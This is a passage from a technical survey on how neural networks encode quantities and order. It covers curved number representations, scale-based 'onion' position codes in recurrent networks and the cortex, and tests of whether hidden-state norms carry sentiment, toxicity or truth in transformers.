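Later years are farther apart along the curve. Distances along it correlate at 0.99 with differences in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is about 5.8 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Modell and colleagues chose the logarithm after finding that even spacing did not fit, so the correlation is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

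### Distance along the curve

The straight-line distance between two points on a rippled curve can be a misleading measure of how far apart their values are. On the curve built from two circles above, points whose values differ by 15 are 1.48 apart, but points whose values differ by 30 are only 0.83 apart, because the position on the faster circle has returned to where it started. Distance along the curve doubles from the first pair to the second, in proportion to the difference in value. The probes for character counts show the same effect. Each probe's response falls as the count moves away from the probe's own value, then partly recovers.

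Small steps don't have this problem, which is why the theorem by Modell and colleagues concerns distance along the curve. If the cosine between the unit vectors of nearby values is a smooth function g(d²) of the distance d between the values, with g(0) = 1 and negative slope at zero, then

‖u − u′‖² = 2 − 2 g(d²) ≈ −2 g′(0) d²

so each small step along the curve is proportional to the change in value. The condition says nothing about distant values, whose vectors may lie close together by accident.

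In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's output follows such curves. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. For each answer, they averaged the hidden states at layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities and compared distances on the two curves.

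They also moved the hidden state in 50 steps from its average for one answer to its average for another, either along the curve or in a straight line. At each step they measured how far the output probabilities were from the curve of normal outputs.

| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure from normal outputs, along the curve | Departure, straight line |
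|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because distances along any two curves will correlate strongly if the curves pass through the same values in the same order with fairly even steps, whatever their shapes. The interventions are better evidence. Moving along the curve shifted the probability smoothly through adjacent answers, while moving along the straight line made it jump between answers that were not adjacent.

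Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for hidden states that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than straight lines did. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77, against 0.42 for straight lines, and for ages it was 0.47 against 0.24.

A straight path also changes the distance from the centre. The midpoint between opposite points on a circle is the centre, where the strength ρ is zero and no value is defined. Near the midpoints of some straight paths, unrelated tokens became more likely than any single answer, as expected if a small radius meant a weak feature. But the midpoints are also unusual states for the model in other ways. Changing only the radius, while keeping the position along the curve fixed, would directly test whether a small radius means a weak feature.

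### Curves from word co-occurrence

Crowding explains why a curve is useful, while the theory of Karkada and colleagues explains how one can arise from text statistics alone. Their main assumption is that how often two words such as "April" and "June" occur together depends only on the time between them, apart from how common each word is:

P_ij = P_i P_j C(|x_i − x_j|)

Here P_i is the frequency of word i, x_i is its position in time, and P_ij is the frequency with which words i and j occur together. Methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose inner products approximate a matrix M with entries close to log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)). Under the assumption, each entry depends only on the interval between the two words. For the twelve months, every row of M is therefore the row above shifted by one place.

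The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sines and cosines, so each principal component of the word vectors rises and falls like a wave over the year. If co-occurrence decays exponentially with the interval, the slowest waves have the largest amplitudes. The slowest sine and cosine pair forms a circle, and the faster pairs add ripples. Years don't wrap around, so by the same argument they lie on an open, rippled curve.

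Karkada and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the month names themselves by erasing all co-occurrences between months from English Wikipedia statistics. They left out "May", which has other meanings. The month vectors still formed a circle in the right order because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and such differences are enough to place the months relative to one another.

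The same assumptions imply that the vectors for all the words in the set have the same norm. The squared norm of a word's vector is its inner product with itself, M_ii, which depends only on the interval between the word and itself, and that interval is always zero. Position in time therefore changes a vector's direction but not its norm. Distance from the average vector does vary, because the earliest and latest years have fewer close neighbours and so lie farther from the average than years in the middle. A radius measured from the average would fall and then rise over the century.

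Real word vectors differ in norm, as the month names in the physics abstracts showed, so the assumption holds only approximately. The proofs also apply only to fixed word vectors. For language models, whose hidden states depend on context, the evidence is that the predicted shapes resemble the observed ones.

### Logarithms, circles and digits

Researchers disagree about how language models represent ordinary numbers. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) found a logarithmic scale on the first principal component of hidden states from six models. The paper compared the steps between groups of numbers around successive powers of ten, which are equal on a logarithmic scale but grow tenfold each time on a linear one. The measured ratio of each step to the last ranged from 0.54 to 1.33.

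The evidence was uneven, however. Numbers were in nearly the right order in five models, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.97, but only 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B. Random letter strings with similar token lengths also reached a correlation of 0.89 in two models, so token length probably explains part of the order. The spacing also depended on the method. With partial least squares, which finds directions that predict the numbers, the ratio between steps ranged from 1.15 to 14.87.

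In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) compared the distances between averaged hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the 16 later layers of a Llama and a Mistral model, differences between the numbers' logarithms always predicted these distances better than differences between the numbers themselves. At the best layers in Llama, the R² was 0.83 to 0.88 for logarithms and 0.14 to 0.32 for plain differences. The result was the same for Euclidean distance and for cosine distance, which ignores norms, so the logarithmic spacing doesn't depend on the norm.

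A linear probe can also recover a number's logarithm, but its accuracy depends on the text. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), the R² for Mistral-7B was above 0.998 on fixed-format prompts and 0.51 on scientific papers.

A second account, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), models a number's vector as a helix, made up of a linear term plus points on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 17, 27 and 37 share one point, which identifies their last digit. Removing the helix dimensions damaged addition about as much as removing the number's whole hidden state. For three of five other tasks, including integer division, principal components captured the relevant structure better than the helix.

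*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports similar wave patterns in the vectors that models assign to number tokens before processing any context. A probe built on these patterns recovered the numbers almost perfectly in several models, but OLMo 2 32B was an exception.

According to a third account, by Levy and Geva, models represent each digit separately on its own circle. Cacioli reports that the logarithm of a number explained 55 to 63 per cent of the variance in distances, against 8 to 15 per cent for its number of digits. This comparison does not directly test the digit account, because counting digits is different from representing each digit on a circle. All three accounts can be partly true at once, since a vector can combine a coarse scale for size with circles for exact digits.

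Here too, clear geometry doesn't prove that the model uses it. Cacioli pushed Llama's hidden states along the direction that best predicts a number's logarithm while the model compared two quantities. At layer 5, this changed the answer probabilities by 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions.

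### Norm and numerical size

None of these experiments tests whether the norm of a number's vector correlates with the number's size. The helix suggests that the correlation would be modest, because each circle contributes the same squared length for every number (cos² + sin² = 1). If the components are perpendicular, only the linear term can make the norm grow.

Evidence from single neurons is mixed. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports number-sensitive neurons in all 17 models examined. Some become steadily more active as the number increases, which could lengthen the activation vector. Others respond most to one value and less to smaller and larger ones.

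*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) uses the norms of number tokens as a stand-in for frequency rather than magnitude, citing earlier findings that rarer tokens usually have larger norms in a model's table of token vectors. Text embedding models showed no consistent difference in how well they handled numbers with larger and smaller norms.

Frequency would seriously confound a test of whether the norm tracks a number's size. In the web text that Cacioli analysed, the frequency of a number n falls roughly as n^−0.77, so 10 appears about 35 times as often as 1,000. If rare tokens have larger norms, large numbers will tend to have larger norms even in a model that doesn't encode size in the norm.

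Averaging could produce the same correlation between norm and number size. The squared norm of an average vector equals the average squared norm of the individual vectors minus their variance. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) found that hidden states vary less for larger numbers, and that this variability closely follows how often the numbers appear in text. Larger numbers would therefore have longer average vectors even if every individual hidden state had the same norm. A fair test would measure the norms of individual states and compare numbers that differ in size but are equally common.

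## Position in a sequence in recurrent networks and auditory cortex

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a single vector, its state, after each token. If it has to repeat the sequence later, the state must hold both the tokens and their order. Some small recurrent networks store the order as scale. Each token adds a vector to the state, and the length of that vector depends on the token's position. Edits to the state show that these networks use the scale to produce their output. However, only the individual contributions are scaled this way, and the norm of the whole state gives almost no information about the order.

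### Three tokens in one state

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained networks on a repeat task. The network reads up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, followed by a marker, and then has to output the same tokens in the same order. Each token it outputs becomes its next input.

They also built a toy model that shows how scale can store order. It adds the first token's vector to the state at full size and multiplies the scale by 0.4 for each later token. Suppose the vectors for three tokens are A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1). The sequence B, A, C then gives the state

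h = 1 · B + 0.4 · A + 0.16 · C = (0.4, 1, 0.16)

To repeat the sequence, the model outputs the token with the largest share of the state, subtracts that token at its scale, and continues with what is left.

| State | Output | Subtract |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 1, 0.16) | B | 1 · B |
| (0.4, 0, 0.16) | A | 0.4 · A |
| (0, 0, 0.16) | C | 0.16 · C |

The model can do this subtraction because it receives its own output as input. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because each output removes a layer and exposes the next.

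The method also works when a token repeats. The sequence B, B, A gives (0.16, 1.4, 0). Subtracting 1 · B leaves 0.4 for B, which is still the largest entry, so the model outputs B again and then A. A scale factor below one half guarantees the right order, because all the later tokens together add up to less than the current one. With a factor of 0.6, A followed by three Bs would give 1 for A and 1.18 for B, so the model would wrongly start with B. With a factor of 0.4, all five toy models that Csordás and colleagues trained repeated every test sequence correctly.

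The states for all six orders of A, B and C have a norm of 1.09, so a probe given only the norm could not tell them apart. Repetition changes the norm, since B, B, B gives 1.56, but this reflects which tokens repeat and not their positions.

### How gates set the scale

The trained networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the state by

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t−1) + z_t ⊙ u_t

Here u_t is a candidate state that the network computes from the current token and the previous state. For each entry of the state, the gate z_t holds a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the candidate enters and how much of the old state remains.

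If all entries share the same gate values, the final state after L tokens contains the candidate from step j multiplied by

z_j (1 − z_(j+1)) (1 − z_(j+2)) … (1 − z_L)

With a constant gate of 0.5, three tokens have scales of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the last token has the largest. If the gate closes from 0.8 to 0.25 to 0.1, the scales are 0.54, 0.23 and 0.1, and the first token has the largest. This simplifies a real GRU, whose candidates and gates also depend on earlier tokens.

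The gates of a GRU with 64 entries in its state closed gradually and together as the sequence went on. In a GRU with 1,024 entries, the gates for different groups of entries closed sharply at different positions, so each token had its own part of the state.

A recurrent network can also represent the latest tokens at the largest scale. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) analyses networks whose weights shrink the state at every step, so older tokens fade. The relation between scale and position therefore isn't the same in every network. In the repeat task, the first token needs the largest scale because the network has to output it first.

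### Editing one token

Csordás and colleagues tested how GRUs with 48 to 1,024 entries store sequences by editing the final state and checking whether the unchanged network then produced the expected sequence. For the scale code, they replaced the token at position j with

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old), where s_j = g ⊙ γ^j + βj + b

The vectors e_old and e_new represent the two tokens, and s_j is the scale at position j. Training fitted the token vectors and g, γ, β and b while the GRU stayed fixed. In the toy example, replacing A with C at the second position adds 0.4 · (C − A) to the state. This gives (0, 1, 0.56), which the model decodes as B, C, C.

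They compared this with an edit that assumes each position has its own linear subspace. They trained a rotation of the state to put each position in its own group of entries, then copied in a group from another sequence's state. In another version, they looked for subspaces that each hold a pair of neighbouring tokens. The table shows the share of sequences that were entirely correct, averaged over five training runs.

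| Entries in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat task, no edit | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scale | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The three edits were not equally hard, because the edit of single-position subspaces changed about half of the positions at once, while the other two changed one token. But this difference can't explain the result for the smallest networks, because the pair edit failed there too. The scale edit also needed a suitable dependence on position, and reached only 21 per cent with γ and β fixed at 1.

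The order of the tokens could be decoded from the final state of the 64-entry GRU, but only by a probe that repeatedly finds the token with the largest magnitude and subtracts it. This probe recovered 97 per cent of sequences, while a linear probe recovered 1 per cent and a small nonlinear network recovered 4 per cent.

The network needs to receive its own outputs as inputs to do the peeling. When Csordás and colleagues trained 64-entry GRUs without this feedback, a linear probe recovered 89 per cent of sequences. The pair edit succeeded 95 per cent of the time and the scale edit 41 per cent. These results also show that the search for subspaces can succeed in a network of this size, so it probably didn't fail in the original 64-entry GRUs because of a flaw in the method.

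Csordás and colleagues attribute the scale code to limited space in the representation. Thirty tokens at nine positions make 270 combinations, which are hard to keep apart in a vector with 64 entries. A scale code needs only 30 directions, one for each token.

The scale edit also worked in the largest GRUs, which have separate subspaces, so its success alone does not establish a pure scale code. The scale s_j has a separate value for every entry, so it can approximate gates that close at different times and even change the direction of a token's contribution. For example, if a token's vector is (1, 1) and its entries shrink by factors of 0.5 and 0.25 per position, its contribution is (0.5, 0.25) at position 1 and (0.25, 0.06) at position 2. The angle falls from 27 to 14 degrees as the length shrinks. The case for scale in the small GRUs therefore also depends on the failure of the subspace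 edits and on the gates closing at the same time.

### Replies on linearity

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent every feature as a direction. Csordás and colleagues present the small GRUs as a counterexample, because a token keeps the same direction at every position and no subspace belongs to one position alone. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) accept this counterexample in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. It does not affect the weak version, which is that some features are directions.

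The code satisfies one part of the hypothesis but not the other. In the toy model, the state is a sum of fixed vectors, with (0, 1, 0) for "B in first place" and (0, 0.4, 0) for "B in second place", so it satisfies the claim that Garg and colleagues call linear representation. It fails their other claim, linear accessibility, because the two vectors are parallel. Any linear probe that outputs 1 for B in first place also outputs 0.4 for B in second place.

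A threshold on B's entry can still identify the first token, since the entry is at least 1 only when B comes first. No single threshold works for the second token, because the entry lies between 0.4 and 0.67 when B is second but not first, between 1 and 1.27 when B is first but not second, and between 1.4 and 1.67 when B is both. Lee and colleagues argue more generally that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset.

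Csordás and colleagues note that an onion code suits recall in order or in reverse order, but not access to an arbitrary position, and they don't know whether it is useful for more complex tasks. Numerical precision also limits how long a sequence the code can store. With a factor of 0.4, the ninth token contributes about 0.0007 times as much as the first. The GRUs still worked with 16-bit numbers that keep only two or three significant digits, possibly because many entries hold redundant copies.

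### Rotation in a network trained on words

Unlike random tokens, the sounds of words follow patterns. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for the scale code in a network that other researchers had trained to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words. The network takes phonemes, the individual speech sounds, as input. It is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network with two state vectors, called the hidden state and the cell state. In this network, each vector has 128 entries.

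Each phoneme's contribution was measured as the difference between the combined state before and after it, which also includes anything the network erased at that step. The norm of this difference was largest for the first phoneme and fell with position. In three untrained networks of the same design, the norm stayed flat, so the decline comes from training.

The direction changed too. Contributions of the same phoneme at neighbouring positions were similar, but at distant positions they were almost perpendicular. A pure scale code would keep them parallel. Momeni and colleagues proposed that each contribution shrinks and turns as position advances, which they call a spiral. Their edit is

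z′ = z + R(p) s(p) ⊙ (x_new − x_old)

where z is the combined state and x_old and x_new represent the two phonemes. The scale s(p) decays exponentially with position p. The rotation R(p) then turns each pair of entries by an angle that grows in proportion to p, at a rate that training fits for each pair.

They replaced one phoneme of a word at random, which often produces a sequence that is not possible in English, and edited the state in both directions. The table shows the share of outputs that were exactly correct.

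| Edit | Word to non-word | Non-word to word |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| Subspace for each pair | 0.173 | 0.227 |
| Scale formula of Csordás and colleagues | 0.631 | 0.901 |
| Decaying scale with rotation | 0.723 | 0.927 |

The rotation helped most from the fourth phoneme on. Late contributions all have similarly small scales, so an angle that keeps changing helps to separate them.

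A more flexible edit might score higher merely because it has more parameters. To check this, Momeni and colleagues added the same rotation to two scale formulas. Rotation raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72 with the decaying scale, but lowered it from 0.65 to 0.62 with the formula of Csordás and colleagues. It added 128 parameters to each, bringing the decaying scale from 768 to 896 and the other formula from 1,024 to 1,152. The most accurate edit, the decaying scale with rotation, had fewer parameters than either version of the other formula, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain its higher accuracy.

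The simplest edit without a fixed formula has one pattern of weights across the entries and one freely chosen number for each position, so position can change only the size and sign of a phoneme's contribution. In single runs, this edit scored 0.635, one with two patterns scored 0.723, and one with eight scored 0.780. The decaying scale with rotation scored 0.729. Scale alone therefore accounts for most of the successful edits, and letting the direction change helps further. But the two-pattern edit does about as well as the rotation and has fewer parameters, so the evidence for a steady rotation is weaker than the evidence for some change of direction.

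When both the original and the target were real words, the scale edit scored 0.994 and the rotation edit 0.996, so the rotation made a difference only for unusual sequences. Accuracy for non-words also rose from 0.722 to 0.866 when Momeni and colleagues excluded those with a run of three phonemes that never occurs in the training words. They conclude that the statistics of English shape the position code. The network's output stage may also correct slightly wrong edits towards familiar sequences.

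Editing only the cell state scored 0.888 on the filtered non-words, almost as high as the 0.899 from editing both states. Editing only the hidden state never worked. These results come from a single trained network, so they don't show that networks of other sizes or architectures would learn the same code.

An even simpler system, a linear recurrent network, can shrink and turn stored vectors, because it multiplies them by the same matrix at every step. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore gives each input a different direction for each age, meaning the number of steps since it entered the network. If the matrix shortens vectors by a factor of 0.8 and turns them by 30 degrees, then after three steps an input's contribution is 0.51 times its original length and perpendicular to its original direction. Its scale and angle depend on its age, not on its position from the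 start of the sequence.

### Responses to speech sounds

Momeni and colleagues then tested the prediction about scale in people. Twenty patients with electrodes implanted for epilepsy monitoring had listened to 152 short spoken sentences. They analyzed recordings from the superior temporal gyrus, a part of the auditory cortex that responds to speech. In this region, 59 of 108 electrodes responded to the sentences, and these came from 9 patients.

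For each phoneme, they averaged the activity between 70 and 150 Hz at each electrode and subtracted the average for the phoneme before it. This gave a vector of 59 changes, one per electrode. They excluded the first phoneme of every word and the whole first word of every sentence, leaving 1,110 vectors. The norm of these vectors tended to be smaller for phonemes later in the word (Spearman correlation −0.38).

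Predictability is an obvious confound. Later phonemes are usually easier to predict, and the cortex responds less to predictable sounds. Momeni and colleagues measured predictability by surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(phoneme | earlier phonemes of the word)

For example, if a quarter of the dictionary words that fit the sounds so far continue with a certain phoneme, its surprisal is 2 bits. They divided the responses into four groups by surprisal and repeated the analysis in each. The norm fell with position in all four, except for a rise at the fourth position in the group with the highest surprisal. Predictability therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole decline, although surprisal still varies somewhat within each group.

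The decline could also come from a cortical response that is strong at the start of a word and then fades, which would not require the cortex to store the order of the phonemes. Momeni and colleagues report no controls for phoneme duration or word length. Either could contribute to the decline, because averaging over a longer phoneme removes more noise, which shortens the vector, and only long words have late positions. The vector also combines 59 electrodes from nine people, so it does not describe the state of any one brain.

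The directions of the responses fit the account only broadly. Changes in the response to two consonants, or to two vowels, were weakly aligned with each other, while changes for a consonant and a vowel were nearly perpendicular. The data contained too few repetitions of each phoneme to test for rotation. Momeni and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from the cortex is correlational. It shows that the size of the response contains information about position, but not that the brain uses that information.

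The brain may track order in other ways. Gwilliams, King and colleagues (2022), in *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 21 people as they listened to stories. They found that the brain holds the three latest speech sounds at once, and that its representation of each sound changes over time.

### Planning a word

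Recordings made before speech are closer to the repeat task, because the brain has to hold a sequence it will produce later. In *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026) recorded from two people with paralysis as they prepared to say nonsense words such as "KahNahSH". The researchers could decode all three consonants before either person tried to speak.

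The consonants' subspaces partly overlapped. In one region, a decoder trained on the third consonant could also distinguish pairs of words that differed in the second, scoring 0.73 where chance is 0.5. The vectors for the same consonant had a cosine of 0.58 between second and third place and 0.30 between first and second. Between first and third place, the similarity was not significant in any region. This decrease with distance resembles the changing directions in the word-repetition network. Krasa and colleagues suggest a decoder that subtracts one position before it reads the next, much as the onion probe does. They also expect noise to limit the length of a plan if later positions have smaller scales.

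By contrast, when monkeys remember a sequence of eye movements, their prefrontal cortex holds three positions in three nearly perpendicular subspaces, according to *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*. Krasa and colleagues add that representations are larger in the subspaces for earlier movements. Scale can therefore vary with position even when separate subspaces already identify each position. A decline in scale, like the one in the auditory cortex, is weak evidence that scale encodes position unless an intervention shows that the scale matters.

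### State-space models

Modern state-space models such as Mamba are also recurrent. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) notes that they have trouble copying long sequences because they compress all tokens into a state of fixed size. This is the kind of pressure that seems to produce scale codes in small GRUs. Mamba's update is also similar to the GRU's:

h_t = e^(Δ_t A) h_(t−1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

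The gate Δ_t determines both how much of the old state remains and how strongly the new token x_t enters. For example, when A = −1, a gate of 0.1 keeps 90 per cent of the old state and scales the new token by 0.1, while a gate of 2 keeps 14 per cent and scales the token by 2.

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, tested the effect of this gate in two Mamba-2 models with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters. The models received a name, then a phone book, and had to return the number for that name. Accuracy became nearly perfect when the researchers increased the gates for the ten digits of the right number, and fell close to zero when they decreased them.

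The scale at which a token enters the state therefore affects the output of much larger recurrent models. But here the scale reflects the token's relevance, not its position. The intervention also doesn't isolate scale, because a larger gate erases more of the earlier state. Yarden and colleagues did not test whether Mamba stores the order of tokens by scale.

In other recurrent networks, the scale of a representation also depends on its relevance during recall. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) describes networks that store two angles and output them one after the other. While they retrieve one angle, their activity shrinks along the directions that represent the other.

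### Transformers

Transformers have less need for a scale code. Their attention heads can read the hidden state of each earlier token, so no single vector has to hold the whole sequence. They also receive explicit position signals. In many current models, attention rotates vectors by an angle that depends on position, a construction that Momeni and colleagues borrowed for their rotation edit.

Normalisation layers would not prevent such a code, because they preserve the ratios between the tokens' contributions. Dividing (0.4, 1, 0.16) by its norm gives (0.37, 0.92, 0.15), and B is still the largest. After the model has subtracted B, normalisation turns (0.4, 0, 0.16) into (0.93, 0, 0.37), which makes A easier to read. Csordás and colleagues used LayerNorm before the output of their peeling probe and found that it made training much faster.

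An attention head could write a scale code, because its output is a weighted sum of vectors from earlier tokens. If each token's weight were 0.4 times the previous token's, the sum would have the same form as the toy model's state. Csordás and colleagues suspect that such codes could appear in large language models, which must fit an enormous number of features into a limited residual stream, but they did not test this. Researchers could test it by applying the scale edit and the subspace edit to a token whose hidden state summarises a short list. If only the scale edit changed the right item in the model's output, the transformer would probably be storing order by scale.

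## Sentiment, toxicity and truth: comparing norm with direction in transformers

The norm of a transformer's hidden state could carry information about what a text means as well as about the order of its tokens. The most direct tests of this use binary labels (positive or negative, toxic or harmless, true or false). A probe given only the norm predicts these labels little better than chance, while a probe given only the direction does as well as one given the whole state. Changing the norm can still damage a model's output, but this does not show that the norm stores a quantity.

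### Three probes for each label

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA (true and false answers to questions), SST-2 and IMDB (positive and negative film reviews), and CivilComments (toxic and harmless comments). For each model and dataset, they trained one linear probe on the raw state h, one on the unit vector h/‖h‖ and one on the norm ‖h‖. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seven models.

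| Label | Whole state | Direction only | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (TruthfulQA) | 73.6 | 73.7 | 54.0 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 88.1 | 88.1 | 50.3 |
| Toxicity (CivilComments) | 79.0 | 78.9 | 51.3 |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 84.9 | 84.8 | 52.2 |

Removing the norm changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points in the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The norm-only probes scored between 45.2 and 57.9 per cent. On TruthfulQA, all seven probes scored above 50 per cent, so the norm may contain a faint signal there, although a small difference in length or wording between true and false answers could produce it.

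The norm-only column is the more important evidence because a linear probe on the whole state could miss information in the norm, which is not a weighted sum of the state's entries. The norm-only probe can also miss information, because it only detects a rising or falling trend. For example, if half of the toxic comments had norm 8, the other half had norm 12, and every harmless comment had norm 10, the norm would separate the two groups perfectly. But a linear probe would find no trend, because both groups would have the same average norm.

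### How much norms vary between models

A norm that hardly varied could not carry much information, so Aparin and Gaintseva measured its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) in ten collections of text, including news, stories, scientific papers and code. The table gives averages over these collections, measured three quarters of the way through each model.

| Model | Last token of the prompt (%) | Generated tokens (%) |
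|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8 | 89.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8 | 15.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7 | 21.1 |

At the end of the prompt, Gemma's norms varied far more than the other models' norms, from 17 per cent in biomedical questions to 88 per cent in scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's additional normalisation of each block's output causes this. Pooling all the tokens of a prompt raised the variation to between 100 and 479 per cent, largely because the pool then includes the first token, which is an outlier.

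Gemma's norms had the widest spread and so the most room to encode a label, but its norm-only probes scored 46.6 to 51.7 per cent. Its other probes were also the least accurate of the seven models, scoring 57.6 to 75.4 per cent on whole states. Scaling the states to length 1 did not improve their accuracy, so the variation in norm probably does not explain the low scores.

### Two-valued labels and graded intensity

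These results do not settle whether the norm tracks intensity. A two-valued sentiment label would hide even a perfect relation between the two. Suppose a network stores sentiment as a projection that runs from −3 for very negative text to 3 for very positive text, and every state also has a perpendicular component of length 4.

| Sentiment | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 5.00 | 4.12 | 4.12 | 5.00 |

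The norm separates strong from mild sentiment. But positive and negative texts have the same norms, so a probe given only the norm would classify texts as positive or negative with 50 per cent accuracy.

Toxicity is a better test because it varies in degree from a natural zero and has no opposite. If toxicity lengthened the hidden state noticeably, the norm-only probe should have scored well above 51.3 per cent. The other features that affect the norm could still hide a small contribution.

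Research on graded properties has mostly looked for directions. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, ranked adjectives such as "pretty", "beautiful" and "gorgeous" by intensity with a vector derived from BERT's hidden states. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (2024) describes building such a vector by subtracting the representation of the weakest adjective on a scale from that of the strongest, for example "good" from "awesome", and averaging these differences over many scales.

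*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a single direction with positive texts at one end and negative texts at the other. Removing this direction eliminated 76 per cent of a model's above-chance accuracy on film reviews, and removing it only at commas caused nearly half of this loss. So the models use this direction, partly at tokens that have no sentiment of their own.

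Studies of emotion usually describe it by valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated a person feels). According to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues extracted 171 emotion vectors from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that valence and arousal were the main axes. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), linear regressions recovered a model's own ratings of emotions, with correlations of 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The emotions also lay close to a circle. On a perfect circle, every emotion has the same radius, so arousal would be a coordinate rather than a length. These ratings compare different emotions, such as joy and sadness, but not mild and strong versions of the same one.

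Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, likewise describe emotion as encoded in directions, and checked their result on eight datasets in five languages. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds causal evidence for directions. In one experiment, moving hidden states along an axis between joy and anger shifted the tone of the output as intended, according to all three blind raters. Moving towards joy left the text fluent, but moving towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity.

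The strength of the evidence behind a claim is a graded property closer to truth. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) trained linear probes to sort 20,611 medical claims into four levels of evidence. The median AUROC across 22 models was 71.8 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random claim from a given level higher than a random claim from outside it, and guessing gives 50 per cent. The signal came largely from the wording of the claims and did not transfer to other medical topics or grading systems. When asked directly, the models graded the claims no better than chance.

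*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) states, but does not test, the usual assumption that intensity corresponds to length along a concept's direction. That length is the state's projection onto the direction, not the norm of the whole state. No published study appears to have tested a norm-only probe on graded sentiment or emotion. Such a test could check whether the norm predicts how far a text's rating is from neutral when text length is held fixed.

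### Scaling the norm at a fixed angle

Aparin and Gaintseva also edited hidden states to study the role of norms in steering. Steering usually means adding a multiple αs of a unit vector s, which points towards a concept, to the hidden state while the model generates text. They computed s from 256 pairs of examples, as the difference between the average hidden states for the two labels.

This addition changes both the direction and the norm of the state. For example, adding 10s to a perpendicular state of norm 10 turns it by 45 degrees and raises its norm to 14.1. A state with a larger norm turns less, so the coefficient α alone doesn't determine how far the edit turns a state towards the concept.

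To control the two effects separately, they set each state to

h′ = β r (γ s + √(1 − γ²) v)

where r is the original norm and v is the unit vector of the part of the state perpendicular to s. The number γ is the cosine between the new state and the concept, and β scales the norm. A state of norm 10 with γ = 0.6 and β = 1.2 becomes 7.2s + 9.6v, which has norm 12. Changing β to 1 gives 6s + 8v, with norm 10 and the same direction.

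They made this edit at every token, three quarters of the way through each model. The table compares the edited model's perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, with the unedited model's. It also shows the percentage-point gain on the concept measures, which were the share of generated texts that were positive or non-toxic and the accuracy on TruthfulQA.

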